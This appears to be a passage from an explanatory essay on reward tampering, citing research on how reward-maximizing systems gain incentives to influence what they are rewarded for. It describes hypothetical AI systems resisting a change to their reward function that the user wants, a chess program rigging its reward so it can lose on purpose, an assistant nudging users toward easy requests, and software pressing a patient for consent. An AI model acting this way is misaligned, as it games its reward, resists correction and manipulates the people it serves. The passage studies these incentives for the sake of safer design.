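*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers systems that judge the whole future by their current reward function. In context A, such an assistant would score a ghostwritten essay by A's standards, and the higher reward in B would be irrelevant. But it might resist a switch that the student wants, because afterward it would stop working toward A's goals. If it also plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, it has no incentive to resist the switch, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from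 accidental changes.

### Whether context is to blame

The incentive can arise even when nobody has split a value up by context. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 to the child and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it does best by asking the mother, and learns nothing from her answer. The incentive disappears if the recommendation depends only on facts the child can't influence, for example if both parents would give the same answer.

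Equal rewards wouldn't be enough to remove it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program is supposed to make White or Black win. The program then plays that side and gets 1 point if it wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse which result will earn the point without changing which side it plays. It does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Even a utility function that ignores context can give a system an incentive to influence what it will be rewarded for. For example, an assistant that gets one point for each completed request can score higher by encouraging easy requests. The problem therefore arises mainly in maximizers that count future rewards and have this kind of influence. Conditioning utility on context makes the problem easier to create by accident, because a badly chosen zero point can't be detected from choices within each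 context.

Removing every incentive to change the context would also go too far. Sen's dinner guest would rather the basket held two apples, and he can politely tell the host that the fruit is running low. The hospital's software may ask a patient for consent if sharing her records would help her, but it shouldn't keep pressing her until she signs. A utility function that scores only what the software does with her records can't distinguish asking from pressing, so the modeler must also score how the software obtains consent.
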